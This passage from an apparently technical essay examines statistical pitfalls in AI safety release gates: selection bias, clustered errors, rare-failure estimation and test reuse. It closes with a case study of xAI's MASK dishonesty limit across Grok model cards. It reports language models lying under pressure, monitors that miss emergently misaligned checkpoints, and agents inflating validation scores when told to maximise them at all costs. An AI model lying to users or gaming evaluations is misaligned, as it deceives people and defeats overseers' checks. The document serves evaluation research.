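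The general question was asked on only eight benchmarks with validated labels, so differences this small may be noise. But a cutoff fitted to ten labels depends heavily on the few failures among them, which number two on average if 20% of cases are failures. Fitting to poor labels can also reproduce the labeller's mistakes. On one benchmark, two language-model judges with the same instructions agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

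*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples of a cutoff that fails while the ranking stays accurate. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. The paper's monitor uses the model's activations at checkpoints during training to predict the share of the model's answers that are misaligned. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if the measured share is above 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted share is above 6%.

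The 6% level was chosen by leaving out one random seed at a time from training runs on four datasets, with three seeds per dataset. The seed determines which examples a run uses, so the left-out runs still come from the same datasets as the rest. This same-distribution split can't show whether the level suits a new dataset. The 6% level is both a pass limit and a cutoff, so changing it also changes which checkpoints count as dangerous.

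On three new datasets, the monitor missed only 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. It did worse when other things changed:

| Change | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 1.8% |
| Reworded prompts for setting up the monitor | 0.984 | 8.8% |
| Training all of the model's weights instead of a small added set | 0.92–0.93 | about 22% |

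Rewording the prompts hardly affected the monitor's ranking but made misses almost five times as common. The monitor also missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger model, Qwen 14B. Refitting it on that model's own training runs reduced its miss rate to 16.4%.

Sometimes no cutoff will work. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on 12,000 social-media posts about nine disasters. They used fixed cutoffs, set for a low false-alarm rate on a separate collection about other disasters. The best of 14 ready-made configurations caught 3.6% of the AI-written posts, while flagging 5% of all posts at random would have caught 5%. The AUROC was between 0.402 and 0.517, so the detectors could barely rank the posts, and a better cutoff would not have helped.

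### Which data to leave out

A split by dataset is informative only if the left-out dataset differs from the others in the way that future data will. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests. Accuracy on the two together was 71.1% when Fomin left them out one at a time, but 44.6% when he left out both at once. The one-at-a-time split therefore understated how much accuracy drops on a new kind of attack.

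The emergent-misalignment monitor did far better on new datasets than in cross-validation. When Nghiem and colleagues left out bad medical advice, one of the four original datasets, the monitor missed 85% of that dataset's dangerous checkpoints for one model and all of them for two others. But only two of the three new datasets produced dangerous checkpoints, and both consisted of bad advice similar to the medical advice in the original four.

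To test this explanation, they removed all the advice data when fitting the monitor and then tested it on advice alone. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the remaining data included encouragement of reckless sports, and 68.0% when it did not. In the second case, the monitor had at most three dangerous checkpoints to learn from for three of the four models, and it missed every dangerous test checkpoint for those models. For the fourth model, it had 65 to learn from and missed 1.9%. The number of dangerous examples may therefore matter as much as their topic.

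Datasets can also share a flaw that stays hidden when a detector is trained on one and tested on another. Zhou and Zhan retrained part of one detector on posts about other disasters, which raised its AUROC on the nine test disasters to 0.817. But they had used the same procedure to produce the AI-written posts in both collections, and it left traces in features such as links, hashtags and length. Seven such features alone gave an AUROC of 0.784 in a comparison of original human posts with factual AI-written ones. When Zhou and Zhan evened out these differences, the retrained detector's AUROC on that comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594.

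### What each check can reveal

| Check | Luck in the choice | A poor fit to another known source | A kind of input missing from all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-distribution split | Yes | No | No |
| Split by dataset | Yes, but mixed with shift | Yes | No |
| Bootstrap of the runs | Partly | No | No |

A developer who uses both kinds of split can tell the effect of luck from that of a change in data source, because only the split by dataset includes such a change. Neither split tests the filter against attackers who rewrite their requests to get past it, so that requires a separate test.

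A bootstrap reuses runs the developer already has, so it can't create new kinds of input. Its result also depends on what it resamples. Nie and colleagues redrew the votes 2,000 times but kept the same solutions. At the 5% limit, the share of invalid proofs that voting rejected had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. This leaves out a further standard error of about 6.4 points that comes from having only 58 invalid solutions. Similarly, running one task many times can't replace testing more tasks.

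Nghiem and colleagues instead resampled whole training runs, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. This gave a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the monitor's miss rate on the new datasets. The interval doesn't account for a change of dataset or training method, and the 22% miss rate after full training is far outside it. A developer could resample whole datasets to include some of that variation, but Fomin had only six datasets of purely malicious prompts, too few for a precise estimate.

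The winner's curse can return in a split by dataset if the developer uses results on the left-out datasets to make a choice. For the models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose which network layer to read by comparing accuracy on the left-out datasets, then reported the AUROC on those same datasets. These figures are therefore naive estimates, and the true loss on new data is probably somewhat larger than the reported 8 to 16.5 points. To avoid this bias, the developer needs at least one more dataset that isn't used to make any choice.

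## Repeated runs, rare failures and repeated attempts

Most of the calculations so far assume 200 independent runs, at least a few misses among them, and a single test of each filter. Many safety tests break one of these assumptions.

### Many runs of the same few tasks

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so developers often run each task several times. Suppose the 200 harmful outputs come from 20 tasks, each run ten times. Outputs from the same task resemble each other, so a filter that misses one will probably miss others.

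The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. With m runs per task, N runs carry as much information as this many independent runs:

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.5, the 200 runs are equivalent to 200/5.5, or about 36, independent runs. More repeats would add little, because even an unlimited number of runs on the 20 tasks would be equivalent to only 40 independent runs.

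For a filter with a true miss rate of 6%, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The effect on a release gate depends on how the miss rate varies between tasks. If it follows a beta distribution, a common choice for such models, the filter misses ten or fewer outputs about 48% of the time, compared with 34% for independent runs. The stricter gate, which allows at most four misses, is affected more. It passes a filter with a true miss rate of 5% about 26% of the time, compared with 2.6% for independent runs.

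Social scientists correct for this with clustered standard errors, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the method to language-model evaluations. If s is a run's score, s̄ the average score and n the number of runs, the formula is:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different runs from the same cluster. When runs in a cluster tend to err in the same direction, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. When a question is answered several times, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages.

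The software library *evalci* (2026) now calculates clustered errors directly from evaluation results. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) measured correlations of 0.37 to 0.55 in the cost of repeated runs, so 712 runs under each condition gave only about as much information as 38 to 45 independent tasks. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and found that intervals that ignored the clustering were typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

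Safety tests of agents also repeat tasks. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle email, calendars and documents, with 24 safety tasks per condition and five runs of each task. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5, those 120 runs would give as much information as 40 independent runs. The lowest unsafe-action rate among the top five models on one agent framework was 7%. Its standard error would then be 4.0 percentage points, rather than the 2.3 points calculated by treating all 120 runs as independent.

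### Splitting and resampling whole tasks

A random split of the 200 runs puts about five runs of every task in each half. A filter that happens to suit these 20 tasks will do well in both halves, so the second half is not independent of the first. With ρ = 0.5, the errors in the two halves have a correlation of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/5), or 0.83, so the held-out result keeps 83% of the bias in the result used for the choice. If the developer instead chooses on ten tasks and measures on the other ten, this bias disappears.

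The bootstrap has a similar problem when it resamples single runs. It then reproduces less than a fifth of the true variance, so it greatly understates the effect of luck. The developer should resample whole tasks, keeping all ten runs of each. The table shows the effect for equally good filters, using a normal approximation.

| Method | Bias removed when working with single runs | Bias removed when working with whole tasks |
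|---|---|---|
| Held-out half | 17% | 100% |
| León and Anderson's bootstrap correction | 17% | 71% |

Resampling tasks is less reliable when there are few of them, and twenty is still few. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, has 500 runs per condition but only ten tasks, and warns that its bootstrap intervals may not have the stated coverage.

When repeated runs of a task usually give the same outcome, they can make a result look more certain than it is. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in two separate sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 in the second. Across all eight attempts, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten. Based on these figures, the standard error of the success rate is about one percentage point for repeats of the same tasks,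 but about three for a new sample of tasks.

### No failures in 200 runs

If the filter misses none of the 200 outputs, the bootstrap correction is zero, as in the earlier example of a clean pass. The ordinary standard error is also zero in this case, which is why *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) uses the exact binomial bound in its release rule.

The exact 95% upper bound, U, follows from:

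(1 − U)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives U = 1.5%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides three by the number of runs and gives the same answer. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against reading zero events as zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

Against a 5% limit, a clean result therefore supports a margin of 3.5 points instead of 5. The bound also has to account for selection and clustering:

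| How the clean result arose | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| One filter, 200 independent runs | 1.5% |
| Best of ten filters, 200 independent runs | 2.6% |
| One filter, 20 tasks run ten times, ρ = 0.5 (beta distribution) | 5.0% |
| One filter, 20 tasks, all runs of a task agree | 13.9% |

In the last row, the developer really has only 20 observations. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same 13.9% bound for a check that let through none of the 20 components it should have rejected.

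A lower limit needs far more runs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error. Even that may be too few for a widely used model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that users often send a model orders of magnitude more queries than its testers did. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has a 99.8% chance of not appearing in 200 runs, but it would occur about 100 times in ten million uses.

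### Estimating failures too rare to see

Several recent methods estimate such rates without millions of runs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make the failure common, measure its rate under those conditions and extrapolate back to the original ones. In their main example, a model completes code that compares two secret tokens. It should use a comparison that always takes the same time, because the timing of an ordinary one can reveal information about the secret. After the model is fine-tuned for security, it typically produces no failures in 2,000 runs.

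ALE needs the model both before and after fine-tuning, and has three steps:

1. Amplify the failure by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the probability of each next token. A setting α controls how far to go. At −1 the result is the fine-tuned model, at 0 the original, and above 0 it moves further in the unsafe direction.
2. Locate a setting α* where failures should be common but not yet near 100%. This step measures how far the outputs have shifted from the original model's, so nobody has to label any failures.
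3. Estimate the failure rate P(α*) from about 1,000 new, labeled runs. The token probabilities of the failed outputs also give the slope s, which is how fast the logarithm of the rate changes with α.

The estimated failure rate at any other setting β is then:

P(β) = P(α*) × exp[(β − α*)s]

In the example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at α* = 4.5, which is enough to estimate the failure rates of both the original and the fine-tuned model. The developer chooses α* before labeling anything, so they can't pick a setting because its failure count happened to be favorable.

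Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. That accuracy is enough to show that a rate is far below a limit of 1 in 1,000, but not that it is just below 1 in 50,000. Four estimates missed by more than a factor of three, so that factor is not a confidence bound. The method covers one specified kind of failure on given prompts, and it assumes that the slope stays about the same all the way back.

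The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model under test. It repeatedly shifts sampling toward partly written outputs that seem more likely to end in a failure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, five steps with a 10% chance each give 1 in 100,000. It finds that methods which treat a model's internal activations as independent tend to overestimate the probability of rare events.

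### Testing again after a failure

A filter with a true miss rate of 6% has about a one-in-three chance of passing the 5% limit on a single test. Over four independent tests on fresh tasks, the same filter has about an 80% chance of passing at least once. Reporting only that pass is a form of selection, and it inflates the margin as much as testing several equally bad filters and stopping at the first one that passes.

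A stricter gate helps but doesn't remove the problem. If the gate allows at most four misses, a filter that truly misses 5% has a 2.6% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 10% chance of passing at least once in four. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of a wrong pass among four attempts leaves 1.25% each, which allows at most three misses per attempt.

Repeating the test on the same tasks gives the filter fewer new chances to do well by luck. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the number of times the agent solved each task correlated at 0.92 between sessions. But tasks that happened to suit the filter the first time will suit it again, so a second run adds little evidence.

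### How feedback spoils held-out data

Developers usually change a filter after it fails. If they test the new version on the same held-out runs, those runs have influenced its design and are no longer independent of it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes limiting how much each test reveals about the held-out data.

Thresholdout puts a program between the developer and the held-out runs. The developer can freely study a separate set of development runs. For each new filter, the program compares the miss rates on the two sets. If the rates are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it reports the held-out miss rate with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single held-out run affects the answers, so the developer can't easily tailor a filter to particular runs.

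In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out runs, provided only a limited number of the developer's results fail to hold up on those runs. That guarantee is of little use with 200 runs, because Thresholdout has to tolerate differences larger than sampling noise. For a 6% miss rate, that noise is 1.7 points, so Thresholdout can't confirm a one-point margin.

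Dwork and colleagues also analyzed the simpler approach of counting how many different filters the feedback could lead to. Suppose the developer learns only whether each filter passed, and stops at the first pass. For given development data, there is then only one possible second filter, because the developer tries it only after learning that the first failed. The same is true of the third and fourth filters. The limit of three misses per attempt therefore still works if the developer uses the same 200 runs for all four attempts.

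An exact score reveals much more than a pass or fail result. The first test could end in about 200 different failing scores, each of which could lead to a different second filter. If the 5% is divided equally among these possibilities, only a filter with no misses can pass on the second attempt. On the third attempt there are about 40,000 possibilities, and even a filter with no misses can't pass. This is a worst case, but it shows why an evaluator who reuses test data should report only pass or fail.

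Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, built this kind of counting into a method called REUSE. They tested it on an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to a classifier of forest types. They ran 30 searches for each method, each with 200 rounds and up to eight changes per round. The table shows the results with 2,000 reused test cases.

| Rule for accepting a change | False improvements accepted, 30 searches | Final gain on new data, points | Gain overstated by, points |
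|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured result | 75 | 7.0 | 0.43 |
| Bonferroni over all comparisons | 0 | 2.4 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.0 | 0.05 |

The ordinary Bonferroni rule ignores the effect of feedback but also accepted no false improvements, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback caused much harm. REUSE did better mainly because it uses more of its error allowance in early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find.

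### Evidence from reused public test sets

Machine-learning researchers have reused some public test sets for many years, apparently with little harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

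Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test to 1.7 points. The later, better models therefore lost less accuracy than the earlier ones, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was an unlikely cause of the drop. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes a study of over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle that likewise found little severe overfitting.

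These findings are only partly reassuring for a release gate, because a model can keep its rank and still fail a fixed limit. The best ImageNet model's error rate rose from 17% on the old images to 28% on the new ones, so it could have met a 20% limit on the first set and failed it on the second. The original test sets also had 10,000 images or more, which makes sampling noise at least seven times smaller than with 200 runs.

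Results on smaller data sets are less reassuring. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes a competition entry tuned on a public leaderboard of 103 images. Large improvements carried over to the private test images, but small ones did not. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) surveys earlier work in which performance often fell between validation and test, especially with about 1,000 observations or fewer. The Ladder, a leaderboard rule that reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, can also fail badly on small samples, according to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016).

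Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer a reason why ordinary reuse does so little damage. They had AI agents develop models on eight data sets, then summarized each strategy in a prompt. New agents that saw only the training data and a 32-token prompt largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can't contain much information about particular test cases.

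The protection depends on the agents' goals and access. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, that score was over 10% better than the score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A developer under pressure to pass a gate may be closer to this case than to ordinary research.

*AIRA_2* (2026) cites a further warning sign from AI research agents in Kaggle-style competitions. Choosing their final entries by test score instead of validation score raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. But the same test scores also determined the medals, so part of the gain is itself winner's curse.

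Feedback on several criteria makes reusing a test riskier. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and merging those that scored well. When the leaderboard revealed only new record totals, the merged system falsely took first place in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard also revealed the task scores of each entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task. The merged system never ranked first on held-out data. The attack was deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. But a release gate with separate limits for several kinds of harm gives similarly detailed feedback.

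Language models can also learn a test directly from their training data, which the ImageNet study did not examine. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, before any fine-tuning, reproduce complete test questions and answers across 20 benchmarks. Limiting the feedback from a test can't help if the model saw the answers in training.

### Fresh tasks, a fixed number of attempts and a full log

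The simplest repair is to test every attempt on fresh tasks rather than on new runs of old ones, because fresh tasks had no influence on the new filter. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) adds that a developer gradually learns what kinds of tasks an evaluator tends to use, even if no task appears twice. It shows that private, randomly chosen tasks slow this learning, but that the evaluator must also keep adding new kinds of tasks.

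A bad filter can eventually pass even if each attempt uses fresh tasks, so the developer also has to fix the number of attempts before starting. A plan for ten attempts allows two misses in each set of 200 independent runs, while a plan for four allows three. A developer who fails every planned attempt can't add more at the same limit.

A log of every attempt lets others check how many there were. If the filter hasn't changed between attempts, the log also makes better use of the data, because the results can be pooled. The filter that truly misses 6% has about an 80% chance of passing at least one of four separate tests. If the developer pools the four tests, the filter can miss at most 40 of 800 outputs, and its chance of passing falls to 13%. The log has to include attempts that the developer abandoned halfway, since stopping a test that is going badly is another way to select results.

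Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, recommend full logging, registering the analysis in advance, and using private, regularly renewed benchmarks. They also warn that complete records of a modern training process can be too large for readers to analyze. A release log can be much shorter, with one line per attempt giving the date, filter version, cutoff, tasks and result. However, the developer writes this log, so an outside evaluator who holds the tasks and runs the tests can give a more reliable count of attempts.

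## What published release decisions show

Outsiders can judge a release decision only by what the developer publishes. Most large developers publish a safety framework with their rules for releasing models, and a model card with test results for each new model. To tell whether selection inflated a safety margin, a reader would need to know when the developer set the pass limit, how many versions of the model and the test it tried, and what results the rejected versions gave. Frameworks and model cards are usually dated, which gives some information about timing, but they contain very little about rejected versions.

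xAI is a good case for a close look. It published a numerical pass limit in 2025, reported results on the same test for many of its models, and removed the limit in 2026.

### How xAI set its limit on lying

The limit applied to MASK, a public test of whether a language model lies under pressure. xAI used 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester puts the model in a situation where a lie would be useful, separately asks the model what it believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

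xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that left its limits to be set in a later version. The draft wrote "X%" for each limit with an example value beside it, which for MASK was a rate below 50%. xAI planned to publish the next version within three months but took six. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without a model card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

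In its finished framework, xAI (2025) accepted a model for deployment if its MASK rate was below 50%, and the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 43%. Both documents are dated 20 August 2025, so xAI adopted the limit after it had released Grok 4 and published it together with the result. However, the limit can't have been derived from that result, because the February draft already set it at 50%.

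xAI's reason for keeping the MASK limit and dropping the others is less clear. The draft had example limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge or skills, for four measures of a model's values, and for MASK. The finished framework kept only the MASK limit and added the limit of 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions. The next table compares the draft's example limits for the six tests with Grok 4's scores. The ProtocolQA score comes from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), and the others come from the Grok 4 card.

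| Test | Example limit | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | 15% | 22.1%, experts | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | 87% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 79%, experts | 76% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 38.4%, experts | 47% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 30% | 35%, leading model | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 79% |

Grok 4 exceeded all six example limits and met the one for MASK. The documents are consistent with xAI keeping only the limits it could meet, but also with xAI changing its mind about what to measure. In the draft, xAI used the limits to judge whether a model's safeguards were adequate, but it measured Grok 4's scores with the safeguards removed. GPT-4 had already exceeded two of the example limits, so they made little sense for a model without safeguards. The new limit also measures the harm more directly, because it counts how often a system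 answers a restricted question.

### The margins on MASK

xAI (2025) kept the MASK limit unchanged in a revised framework of 30 December 2025, and it stayed in force until 30 June 2026. The table shows the results from seven model cards.

| Date of card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Margin to 50%, points | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | 7 | 1.6 |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | −21.9 | 1.4 |
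| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 3 | 1.6 |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | −13 | 1.5 |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20, modified test | 27% | 23 | 1.4 |
| 14 July 2026 | Grok 4.5, regraded test | 0.67% | No limit | – |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6, regraded test | 1.90% | No limit | – |

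The standard errors assume 1,000 independent questions, each asked once. For Grok 4.20 this is a guess, because xAI didn't give the size of the modified test.

Grok 4's margin is too wide for luck to explain. The best of K equally good candidates has an average bias of at most √(2 ln K) standard errors (see the theory section). For 10,000 candidates, this limit is 4.3 standard errors, or 6.8 points, which is still less than the seven-point margin.

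Grok 4.1 Thinking, by contrast, has a margin smaller than its standard error. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 49% or lower about 27% of the time. If xAI had picked the best of three equally good versions with independent errors, the average bias would be 1.3 points, which is more than the margin. Versions of the same model probably lie on many of the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, xAI would have to choose from about eight versions to produce an average bias of one point. xAI also rounded the rate to a whole percentage, so the measured margin could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

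The other two passes on the original test fall in between. Grok 4 Fast with reasoning passed by three points. Picking the best result from about 20 equally good versions with independent errors would produce an average bias that large. Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking passed by four points, and a bias of that size would take about 100 such versions.

A stricter gate could have required the 95% upper bound to be below 50%. Grok 4 Fast with reasoning would have passed, with a bound just under 50%, and Grok 4.1 Thinking would have failed, with a bound of about 52%. These calculations only show for which models it would matter if xAI had tried several versions and kept the best, and are not evidence that it did so.

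### Models that failed and came out anyway

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) appeared six days after the framework. The model's rate of 71.9% was about 22 points over the limit, far too much to be bad luck. xAI expected people to use the model for programming and not as a general assistant, so it concluded that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the website AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that xAI hadn't directly acknowledged breaking its own rule.

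xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has one result on each side of the limit. The model met it with reasoning switched on and missed it by 13 points with reasoning switched off. The framework doesn't specify whether every mode has to pass.

xAI also tested Grok 4 Fast with three extra sentences in its instructions, which told it to answer truthfully and not to mislead the user. The dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without it. The released model didn't have these sentences in its instructions, and xAI used the higher figures as its main results. A company that wanted the widest possible margin could have added the sentences and reported 21%, so this counts against deliberate selection. The drop of 26 points is also more than 16 times the standard error. The wording of the instructions mattered far more here than luck did.

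xAI released every model in the table, including those over the limit. In practice the limit was therefore not a release gate. If selection did inflate a margin, it changed what xAI reported but probably not what it released.

### A modified test and a deleted limit

xAI tested Grok 4.20 on "a modified version" of MASK and didn't explain what it had changed. It reported a rate of 27%, next to 43% for Grok 4, which is the same rate Grok 4 got on the original test. Either Grok 4 happened to get 43% on both versions, or xAI compared results from two different tests. If it compared different tests, part of the improvement may come from the change in the test.

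Grok 4.20 can also run as a group of cooperating agents. xAI reported no MASK result for this mode because the test replaces the instructions each agent needs. Users therefore got the mode without a published result to compare with the limit.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 has no numerical limits, on MASK or anything else. Grok 4.5 came out eight days later, on the date of Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The company, under its new trading name SpaceXAI, published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) on 14 July. It now used MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and described the 0.67% result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

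Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on the regraded test, so it would have passed even if the old 50% limit had not been removed. We don't know how it would have done on the original test. There are good reasons not to count role-play as lying, but the old limit applied to a test that did count it. Neither the April nor the July card reports results for one model under both kinds of grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% reflects greater honesty. The size of the test may also have changed, since 0.67% of 1,000 questions isn't a whole number.

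SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that the model was below the safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge in the company's June framework, but the framework gives no numbers for these thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on VCT, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists. If one of the thresholds is a VCT score, it must be above 67.4%, but nobody outside the company can calculate the margin.

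### What an outsider could detect

Publication dates are the easiest thing to check. xAI published the limit before the results for Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. For Grok 4, it published the limit and the results on the same day, after the release. For Grok 4.20, the limit had been published earlier, but the test had since changed. For Grok 4.5, there was no longer a limit.

The number of candidates is much harder to find out. xAI evaluated Grok 4.20 throughout its training, so it probably had safety results for several versions, but the card doesn't give their scores or explain how xAI chose the final one. Such a count is possible. The Grok 4.6 card reports that, in an experiment on making the model run faster, an earlier version of Grok 4.6 tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which are now in use. None of these cards gives a similar count for the MASK results.

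Without a count, a reader can look for results that cluster just inside a limit. Four of the six results on the original MASK test are between 43% and 49%, and the next is 63%. If a company nudged its models under the 50% limit, we would expect many results just below it and few just above. But six results from closely related models are too few to show a pattern, and the unused figure of 21% for Grok 4 Fast is evidence against nudging.

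Published figures sometimes change without any selection. With Grok 4.1, xAI disclosed that results in earlier cards came from only the English prompts in a refusal test meant to cover six languages. Grok 4's VCT score is 60% in its own card and 55% in the Grok 4.20 card. The earlier score excludes questions with images, and the later card doesn't mention excluding them, which may explain the difference. That five-point difference is larger than three of the four margins by which models passed the original MASK test.

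### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly define their thresholds in words. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and defines capability thresholds as the points at which particular abilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that thresholds vary between frameworks.

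A company can't move a threshold written in words by two points to fit a result, but it still has to decide which test scores count as meaningful help to a novice. That decision acts as a second threshold. The framework's date shows when the company chose the wording, but not when it chose the scores, which it may never publish.

Anthropic also publishes an overall judgment of the risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company rated the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions as "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 risk report, it raised a similar rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support the lower rating. A verbal rating has no standard error, and a bootstrap can't correct it. But the change made the company's position look less safe, which a company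 selecting flattering results would be unlikely to do.

Anthropic also shows some outsiders more than it publishes. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the company's February report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a second version from March. METR published both reviews and explained how they differ, so readers can check whether its judgment changed.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on risk tiers, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and how the company updates the framework and approves changes. Google DeepMind is on the third version of its framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). That version covers more kinds of risk and refines how the company assesses them. The announcement has an update from April 2026. Numbered versions and update dates help outsiders see when a rule changed. They would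 help more if each model card also listed the version that applied and the scores that would have stopped the release.

### Safety margins and reporting standards

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explicitly requires a safety margin. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They then decide whether each risk is acceptable, allowing a margin that suits that risk.

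The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, such as possible improvements in a model's abilities after the test. It also has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as a test that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that may not hold. The Code sets no number or formula for the margin. It doesn't mention selection bias either, but selection bias is a weakness in the assessment, so the margin has to allow for it.

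On MASK, sampling error alone requires a margin of 2.6 points at 95% confidence for a rate near 50%. Choosing the best of ten equally good versions could add as much as 2.4 points of bias. Three sentences of instructions changed one model's rate by 26 points, and customers can write their own instructions. A margin wide enough to cover a change of that size would have ruled out every model that xAI tested on the original version of MASK.

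xAI's June framework follows the Code closely and promises "a margin of security", but doesn't give its size. METR (2025) has published a template for company frameworks that draws mainly on the Code. Its section on accepting risks has places for a comparison with similarly safe or safer models and for an estimate of when the developer will reach higher tiers.

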